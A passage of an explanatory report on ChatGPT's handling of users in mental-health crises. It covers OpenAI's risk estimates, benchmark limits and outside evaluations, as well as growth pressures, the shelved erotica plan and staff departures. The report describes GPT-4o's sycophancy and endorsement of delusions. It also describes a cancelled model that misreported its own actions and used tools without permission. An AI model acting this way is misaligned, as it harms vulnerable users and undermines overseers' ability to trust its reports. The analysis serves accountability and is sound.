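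Some of the institute's recommendations would help a caring parent act sooner but would make Amara's position worse. It wants alerts to contain more detail about the conversation, and it suggests compulsory parental links as one way to reach teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's. A safer design would let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and let reviewers choose whom to contact. For teenagers with no safe adult to name, a hotline number may be the most useful part of a reply, but in the October tests it had almost disappeared from the answers about depression.

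## Have the changes made ChatGPT safer?

There is good evidence that ChatGPT replies better to adults in crisis than it did under GPT-4o. OpenAI's own tests and several outside comparisons all show an improvement, though they differ on its size. It is much less certain that fewer people come to harm, because almost all the tests measure the chatbot's replies rather than what happens to users.

### How many users may be at risk?

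OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were at risk on 27 October 2025. The table applies them to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
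| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The suicide figure of 1.2 million counts people, each of whom may have had several conversations, although heise online's news report *ChatGPT* gave it as a number of conversations. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, that would mean at least 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other groups.

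None of these figures counts the people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of the 560,000 were probably ill before they used ChatGPT. At the normal rate of new psychotic illness, only about 4,100 of its users would have a first episode in any given week. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly total, which could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each time.

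The estimate may also leave out people like Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who believed in an imaginary formula. The 0.07% covers only possible emergencies, and OpenAI classed "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, so someone who held such a belief calmly might not be counted.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its figures considerably. The hypothetical classifier described earlier, which caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other users, shows why. At a rate of 0.07%, a million users include 700 with signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier would correctly flag 630 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other users, so a small change in its false-positive rate would change the total considerably.

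- The classifier finds 630 of the 700 and misses 70.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, which is 9,993 people.
- It therefore flags 10,623 people, of whom 630, or about 6%, are real cases.

Simply counting the flags would suggest that about 1.06% of users were affected, 15 times the true share. OpenAI's estimate was 0.07%, so its real system must be much more selective than this one, or its staff must correct for false alarms.

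Even a very selective classifier can give a misleading estimate. Suppose OpenAI's software flagged 700 users per million, or 0.07%, but 500 of those flags were mistakes. If the 200 correct flags covered 90% of the real cases, the true share would be about 0.02%. If instead all 700 flags were correct but the software caught only half the cases, the true share would be 0.14%, about six times as high. Readers would need the classifier's error rates and the sample size to narrow this range, and OpenAI included neither in its October post.

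False alarms also affect measurements of ChatGPT's replies. If most of the flagged conversations come from novelists and students, a model's average score can rise because it answers them better, even if its replies to people who are ill barely change.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

To check the October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's replies to real users fell short of the company's guidelines, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate replies to difficult conversations, and had software grade replies to more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area.

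| Test | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic: fall in failing replies | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Clinicians: fall in undesired replies | GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Automated tests: share of replies that passed | GPT-5 of 15 August | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |

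The live-traffic figures are the closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave only the relative changes. A 65% fall could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. heise online took the 80% reduction to mean that more than 20% of replies still failed, which doesn't follow. The figure for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced over the same period, so the new model may not account for the whole reduction.

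The automated tests show the largest gains, partly because of how OpenAI chose the questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A newer model will tend to do better on such cases even if it isn't better overall. For example, if two equally good models, A and B, each fail 10% of the time at random, and engineers test both on 1,000 conversations in which A failed, A will score 0% and B about 90%.

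OpenAI's tests were less extreme than that, since the August model passed some of them. But scores rose by far the most in the two areas with new tests, mental health and emotional reliance. On the older self-harm tests in the same addendum, scores rose only from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. Selection could explain some of this difference. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had worked on suicide since 2023 and had more left to fix elsewhere.

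A reply can also pass and still be useless to a frightened person, because OpenAI defined a pass in the addendum as a reply that contains nothing its policies disallow.

The clinicians compared the new October model with GPT-4o, while the other tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. heise online remarked that OpenAI hadn't explained the switch. In the clinicians' ratings of mental health conversations, GPT-4o failed about 1.6 times as often as the October model. In the automated test, the August GPT-5 failed about nine times as often as the October model (73% of replies compared with 8%). Together, these results would implausibly mean that the August model failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o, even though Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The tests evidently used different conversations, different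 standards or both, so none of the percentages measures the overall improvement.

### What the clinicians' disagreement implies

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. If they had rated the replies by tossing coins, they would have agreed on about 50%, so the ratings contain information but also a lot of noise.

Noise of this kind can hide part of an improvement, so the clinicians' modest figures may understate how much the model improved. Suppose each clinician misjudges a random 15% of replies. Two of them would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75% of replies, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true share of bad replies fell from 50% to 20%, a reduction of 60%, these clinicians would record a fall from 50% to 29%, a reduction of only 42%.

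The samples add more uncertainty. They total 1,814 replies, which matches the "more than 1,800" that OpenAI's experts reviewed, so each sample probably includes replies from both the new model and older ones. If half of the 677 mental health replies came from GPT-4o and half of those were bad, the true reduction could be between about 26% and 50%.

However, clinicians don't disagree at random. One psychiatrist may want ChatGPT to contradict a delusion immediately, while another would first ask about sleep. In such cases, the software has no single right verdict to apply. The 92% score shows that the model's replies usually followed OpenAI's rules, not that 92% of psychiatrists would have approved of them.

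### Later models

The improvement hasn't been steady. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, less than six weeks after the October update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the mental health and emotional reliance tests, but better than the August model. Early measurements on real users suggested a slight improvement in mental health and a decline in emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

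In 2026 OpenAI also used tests in which a program simulates a difficult user and responds to what the model writes. The table, from OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the share of the model's messages that stayed within OpenAI's policies. The card was published on 6 August, the day GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

| Subject of the simulated conversation | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
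|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The June update greatly improved results on OpenAI's self-harm tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half of that gain. The share of replies that failed tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 71% chance of no failures with the June model and a 35% chance with Sol. Real users would see far fewer failures, because the test cases are deliberately hard and OpenAI runs them without the classifiers that block some bad replies in ChatGPT.

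OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant. It released Sol anyway, noting that experiments on live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. When it released HH, OpenAI had also given a reassuring live test more weight than a warning. The live test for Sol at least measured unsafe replies rather than whether users liked the model.

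A live A/B test can easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI recognised this in November 2025, when it described its A/B tests as relatively small, with wide error bars. Suppose the old model gives one unsafe reply in every 100,000 messages and the company compares a million messages from each model. The old model would give about 10 unsafe replies. If the new model gave unsafe replies twice as often, it would give about 20, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

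These scores can't be reliably compared with those of October 2025, when the mental health score was 92.6% rather than 98.1%, because the tests differ. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final reply in a fixed conversation, which often contains bad replies from older models. The simulated tests start a new conversation and score every message, including easy ones near the beginning. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, test questions and grading software change. Models in the same table can be compared, at least roughly.

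OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the company's safety tests, and much better in conversations where signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually. Because Sol's results on self-harm had worsened, matching it doesn't establish that Astra is as safe as the June model was. OpenAI has continued to run the simulated conversations, which also appear in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October. It has also added MentalHealthBench, a public test that it developed with more than 80 licensed experts and that also covers everyday difficulties such as stress and strained relationships.

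OpenAI's figures on long conversations are encouraging but limited. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, but the results it showed covered requests for self-harm instructions, not delusions. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that training the model to use earlier context had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in a separate chat, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. Users in its tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the safety notes, which suggests that the extra caution has little downside for most people.

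### What outside researchers found

In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better and gave advice suited to the condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. She called the recommendations "beautifully done". Her only criticism was that GPT-5 couldn't recognise a harmful pattern that developed over many exchanges. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokeswoman, responded that the company had made meaningful improvements in long conversations.

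The MIT lab that had studied emotional dependence with OpenAI also tested the new model. The model did significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

The most relevant evidence on delusional spirals comes from Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026). *DelusionEval* tested newer models on conversations from 18 of the 19 users in the Stanford chat logs. Each model saw the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The user's next message then came from the original transcript, regardless of what the model had written. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, grouped into categories.

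| Type of behaviour | Replies in the original conversations | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

The original conversations are a poor baseline because the researchers had picked excerpts that showed delusional behaviour. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, the rate of that behaviour fell from 86% to 50%. Part of the drop comes from this selection effect, which also inflates OpenAI's automated results. Memory and hidden instructions in the original app may account for some of the rest. If so, the test understates ChatGPT's delusional behaviour with these users.

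Comparing GPT-5.4 with a retest of GPT-4o is fairer, and still shows a fall of about 69% in delusional behaviour, but only about 40% in sycophancy. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies, so GPT-4o seems to have been a regression that OpenAI later corrected.

Long conversations remained a weakness that a test with no earlier messages would miss. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, delusional behaviour also became more common as the conversation got longer.

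DelusionEval relies on the same imperfect automated labelling as the earlier study of the chat logs, and 18 people can't represent all users. Replaying a transcript also makes a new model continue a conversation that has already gone wrong, when the new model might have kept it from going wrong. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison that covers suicide and self-harm. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, using 200 simulated patients and conversations of up to 20 turns. Its scripts are secret so that companies can't train their models to pass. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on both suicide (96.4) and self-harm (98.8).

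The models were much better at responding to a risk than at finding out more about it. They averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, for example by asking for more information. A chatbot that never asks whether someone has a suicide plan may offer only sympathy and a hotline number when the person needs an ambulance.

K-Bench doesn't test delusions, and its simulated patients may be easier to help than real ones. Vowels and colleagues checked whether these patients sounded realistic by comparing them with real users of a mental health chatbot, but that chatbot had excluded anyone at risk. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the simulated suicidal patients write as suicidal people do. Clinicians rating the same transcript agreed on the level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

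Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from several companies, covering suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role play and creative writing about suicide. This weakness is serious because a delusional spiral can begin as fiction, as one did for a person in the Stanford chat logs.

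These benchmarks also cast some doubt on OpenAI's reason for routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Vowels and colleagues found no average benefit from more reasoning, and Moore and colleagues found only small effects for GPT-5.4 that could have been chance. But both teams varied the amount of reasoning within recent models, whereas OpenAI was choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5-thinking. Moving someone off GPT-4o was probably worthwhile regardless of OpenAI's reason.

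Few of the outside tests are wholly independent of OpenAI. The company helped to fund DelusionEval, gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations, now employs one of K-Bench's researchers, and gives money to Common Sense Media. But these groups also published results unfavourable to OpenAI, and their agreement that newer models handle clear crises better is more convincing than any one score.

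### Better replies and fewer people harmed

A safer reply helps only if it changes what the user does. A user can ignore a hotline number, and a person with a fixed delusion may decide that the chatbot is part of the conspiracy. But Brooks's recovery after consulting Gemini suggests that replies can matter a great deal, at least for some people. If ChatGPT had honestly answered even a tenth of his 50 or more requests for a reality check, he would have had about five chances to stop.

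OpenAI's estimates of users at risk can't show whether harm has fallen, because Heidecke's team made them after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and there is no comparable figure for the spring of 2025. If OpenAI still holds enough conversations from that time, it could run the same classifier over both periods and publish the two rates along with the classifier's error rates. Even then, a fall might mean that users had started to hide their thoughts from ChatGPT, or that the most vulnerable had moved to another chatbot. Those who moved might be less safe, since scores for handling risk in K-Bench ranged from 52 to 96.

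A gradual release would provide a better comparison. OpenAI could give a safer model to a random half of a group of users first and count how many in each half later showed signs of psychosis or mania. At a base rate of 0.07%, it would need about 500,000 users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The main difficulty is that a spiral can take weeks to develop, and OpenAI couldn't decently withhold a model it believed to be safer for that long. It could instead measure whether conversations that were already going wrong ended sooner, and whether those users showed fewer signs of psychosis or mania a week later.

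All of this evidence would still come from text. A long-term study combining chat logs with medical records could show whether fewer people are hospitalised or die, and would also help to settle the question of cause. Hospitals could also repeat the Vanderbilt and Danish searches of patients' notes every few months. They would have to record whether doctors had asked about chatbots, because doctors now know to ask, and this could raise the number of recorded cases even while fewer people were being harmed.

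## Did growth targets and safety still conflict after the changes?

GPT-5 gave safer replies than GPT-4o, but many users liked it less. In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis, according to Schechner and colleagues. Users complained that it was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

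### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

During a question-and-answer session with Altman on Reddit, one user argued that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". The user wrote that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". This could be praise to a product manager or a warning to a psychiatrist. The comment doesn't show which reading is right, because the user didn't say whether the friendship with GPT-4o had replaced other friendships or added to them.

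Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026 the company set the date for 13 February and said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, so the true number was probably several times higher. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so more than 0.1% of the people who had the choice used it.

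Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o said that newer models didn't understand them in the same way. OpenAI had made some of the changes they disliked deliberately, adding safeguards to detect health concerns and discourage close attachments. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from a friendly chatbot, for example by practising social skills. She also thought some users would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports research which found that some people grieve when a company updates their AI companion's personality.

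The case for retiring GPT-4o was that it was still much more likely to encourage delusions. In the DelusionEval retest, half of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 16% for the later GPT-5.4. After August 2025, people had to pay for GPT-4o and select it, so those who kept using it probably included many of the users most attached to it. A small share of users could therefore have accounted for a large share of the risk.

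To give these users some of what they missed, OpenAI let people choose a tone such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth. It said it had considered their feedback when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some still tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves through the API, where it was still available. Their versions would lack ChatGPT's break reminders, so the retirement may have left a few very attached people with less protection than before. The retirement still seems justified on balance, though six weeks' notice at most was short for people who depended on the model.

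### The October "code orange"

By October 2025 OpenAI was worried about Google, whose Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people who could read the company's Slack told the Times that he described the pressure from competitors as the worst OpenAI had ever faced. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

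Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that Turley said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. They paraphrase this remark, so the word "safer" may be theirs. If Turley wrote only that the new version wasn't connecting, it was an ordinary product complaint. Schechner and colleagues separately report the code orange and a push for faster growth, but not the 5% goal or the remark about the chatbot.

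A growth target of this kind doesn't require anyone to become dependent on ChatGPT. Suppose its 800 million weekly users visited on an average of 3.5 days a week (an invented figure). ChatGPT would then have 400 million users on a typical day, and a 5% increase would mean 20 million more. OpenAI could reach that by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by getting each existing user to visit on one extra day about every six weeks.

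Very attached users could add little to such an increase. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed possible heightened attachment. Even if they all visited every day, they would be only 0.3% of the 400 million. The more likely danger is that a company makes its chatbot warmer to attract the other 20 million, and the 1.2 million get the warmer version too.

GPT-5.1 may be an example of continued conflict. OpenAI released it in November after considering complaints that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's warmth, and in OpenAI's tests the new model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version. The decline was small and the model had changed in other ways, so warmth may not have been the cause. That month, WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported the company's claim that it had significantly reduced sycophancy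 while keeping ChatGPT's "warmth". The claim and the test result could both be true, because a chatbot can flatter people less and still become easier to depend on.

In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of its restrictions. The update that helped ChatGPT recognise distress was then less than two weeks old, and OpenAI didn't publish its measurements until 27 October. Those measurements covered the chatbot's replies, not users' health.

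### The December "code red"

In November, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. In early December Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, so slower growth threatened its ability to pay.

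In his memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said, for example, that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". Votes on that site resemble the choices between replies that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He also wanted more personalisation, which combines memory with the ability to mirror a person's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspected that this feature had worsened users' mental health problems.

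OpenAI's spokeswoman answered that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. She said this made it possible to improve ChatGPT's warmth "without it becoming overly agreeable".

In the published extracts of the memo, Altman asked for better use of user feedback but didn't tell anyone to drop vetting by professionals. The extracts therefore don't support Tangermann's reading, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, that user feedback would replace this vetting, even at the cost of more sycophancy.

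OpenAI's promise to balance user feedback with other measures means little unless the company explains how much weight each one gets, or publishes sycophancy scores for each new model so that outsiders can see the result. It had also combined them when it trained HH, and the mixture failed because users' approval counted for too much.

The dispute among OpenAI's leaders was mostly about how to divide resources, not about safety. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers preferred work that might lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can outthink people at almost everything. The spokeswoman denied any conflict and said OpenAI planned to share the benefits of such a system through wide use of AI tools.

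Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to the same kind of source. Schechner and colleagues don't report that these employees were worried about safety. GPT-5.2 later scored higher than any other model on suicide and self-harm in the K-Bench comparison, so the rush doesn't seem to have made its replies to suicidal users worse. That score is weak evidence of the memo's effects, because OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 only about a week after Altman sent the memo.

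### The dispute over erotica

In August 2025 Altman told Cleo Abram, a video journalist, that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal. He was proud that it hadn't given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar". Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts the two statements. They don't strictly contradict each other, since writing erotica on request is different from designing a character to seduce people. But the second statement announced a form of sexual content, which Altman had earlier named as a temptation to chase growth.

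He defended the feature by arguing that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", as cinemas do with R-rated films, and said it would still respond to users in a mental health crisis. Mark Cuban, a businessman, doubted that the company could keep children out. He added that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be, or whether the feature might harm young adults.

A few hours before the announcement, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. The company said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users. Altman's post surprised his staff and frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

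OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026. All eight members opposed the plan, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports, citing the Journal. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead, so it apparently sought the experts' advice too late to affect its basic decision.

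Employees raised similar objections, fearing compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. OpenAI planned to allow only text at first, but the software meant to exclude minors misclassified roughly one in ten of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes another problem. When engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out.

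The December launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. It said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, although TechSpot reports that it also wanted to focus on other products. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica remained.

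OpenAI kept working on the plan for about two months after the council members objected, and The Next Web suggests that investors may have made the decisive objection. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The safety arguments may have succeeded partly because little money was at stake.

### Departures from the safety and policy teams

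Andrea Vallone, who led the research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, told colleagues in October 2025 that she was leaving OpenAI. Her team had produced that month's report on 170 clinicians and the updated model. On LinkedIn she described her subject as "a question with almost no established precedents". She joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic in January and works on its alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

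Two people familiar with Vallone's exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), the newspaper's report, lists her among senior staff who left because the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, but that explanation fits her poorly because her work was about ChatGPT. The "impossible" mission is a more plausible reason for her exit, but that account comes from two anonymous people, and Vallone didn't respond to either newsroom's request for comment.

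OpenAI confirmed Vallone's departure and said it was looking for a replacement. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, rejected the wider claim about research, saying long-term work still received most of the company's computing power. In the statement Criddle quotes, he doesn't address Vallone's reasons for leaving.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, alleging sex discrimination against a male employee. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products, and she had told colleagues that she opposed the plan for erotica. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the Journal, according to Futurism. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The timing is somewhat suspicious, but the published accounts include no document showing which side is right.

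In August 2025 Joanne Jang stopped leading the Model Behavior team, which had warned that HH felt off, to start a group exploring new ways for people to interact with AI. OpenAI put the rest of her team under Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training. This could help them correct a model's manner early, but they now report to the person responsible for the training they may need to criticise.

A bigger reorganisation followed in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports critics' objection that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay or block a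 product.

HH gives some support to both sides. Engineers might have noticed that the training rewarded flattery too heavily if its testers had been involved earlier. But the testers raised doubts before the release, and by then they needed the authority to stop it.

Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left in July, less than a year after joining. 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型安全引发担忧 AI伦理负责人离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, cites a person familiar with the matter who said she was the company's only full-time ethicist and had no successor. Her work dealt partly with how people interact with AI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) links her exit to growing concern about safety, but she declined to comment, so her reasons are unknown.

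OpenAI lost much of its experience with vulnerable users through these departures, but they don't prove that its leaders were pushing safety staff out. Simo, who had argued for putting more into ChatGPT, stepped down the same July, citing a long medical recovery. OpenAI had also added expertise, including a full-time psychiatrist hired in March 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*.

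### Can safety staff stop a release?

After HH, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had become less honest with users about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead with a task or use outside tools without asking permission.

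Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor, told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off". Making a model more cautious can make it give up too easily. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) credits the company for not shipping a faulty product.

The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes drop a nearly finished model for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would drop one for making users emotionally dependent. An assistant that misreports its own actions is also bad for business, because customers would complain, as they did about HH. A chatbot that made lonely people dependent might be very popular, and its users might complain only when OpenAI took it away.

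A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse results on self-harm. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, but Jain's published remarks and the company's statement don't cover who makes such decisions or whether the head of safety systems can block a launch if Altman disagrees.

Public reporting also doesn't establish whether OpenAI met the 5% target, replaced it or changed how it measures growth in 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million to more than a billion by September, but weekly figures don't show how many people used it every day.

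### A lonely user who comes back every day

A man who lives alone might talk with ChatGPT for 40 minutes every evening and say it helps. OpenAI, which calls its aim "healthy engagement," would probably regard him as a success, since people seldom return to a tool that does nothing for them. His own opinion should count too, because it is better evidence of whether his evenings have become easier than any classifier's output.

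He can't easily judge how his evenings would have gone without it. He might be rehearsing conversations that he later has with his neighbours, or he might have stopped phoning his sister. Either way, he counts as one daily active user. In the MIT trial, the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent, though the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT caused this. To call his use healthy, OpenAI would need to ask about the rest of his life, perhaps with a short optional survey every few months on how often he sees other people. Its own definition of emotional reliance already depends on how ChatGPT use affects the rest of a person's life.

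Altman's argument for adult freedom is stronger here than it was for erotica. Nobody would stop the man from watching television every night, and taking away his main comfort could be cruel. But OpenAI can respect his choice without training the chatbot to flatter him. He should also know that the company can change or withdraw a model, as GPT-4o's users discovered. The personality settings give him some control, though the people most likely to become attached may also choose the warmest setting.

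Gretchen Krueger, the former policy researcher who had objected to Replika, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep users coming back "presented risks". The man's case partly supports a stricter view, that any target for return visits rewards dependence. He already visits every day, so a target for daily users gives OpenAI no reason to keep him talking for longer. But if he joined a choir and began using ChatGPT on only two days a week, OpenAI would record his recovery as a 71% drop in his contribution to the average daily count.

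Other businesses have the same problem. A physiotherapist who charges by the session earns less when patients recover, yet most still try to cure them because of professional rules and their consciences. Rejecting all growth targets would also rule out counting people who return for recipes. It therefore makes more sense to balance OpenAI's growth targets with safety obligations than to abolish them.

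OpenAI could leave users who show signs of heightened attachment out of its growth figures. In the earlier example, this would remove at most 0.3% of daily users, and keeping them attached would no longer improve the figures. OpenAI would have to classify private conversations to do this, but it already did so to produce its estimates. Managers would still be tempted to make ChatGPT warmer for everyone else.

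OpenAI could limit that temptation by refusing to release any model that does worse on emotional reliance than the one it replaces. This rule would have blocked GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because small differences can arise by chance, the company would need to set a margin of error before anyone had seen the new model's scores or its effect on daily users.

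## What do the lawsuits and government investigations allege, and how does OpenAI answer?

The public knows about OpenAI's growth targets and safety disputes mainly through journalists. A court can order the company to hand over the underlying records and its executives to testify under oath. By December 2026, 33 private lawsuits against OpenAI were before one judge in San Francisco, nine states had sued, and the federal consumer protection agency was investigating.

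### From one lawsuit to dozens

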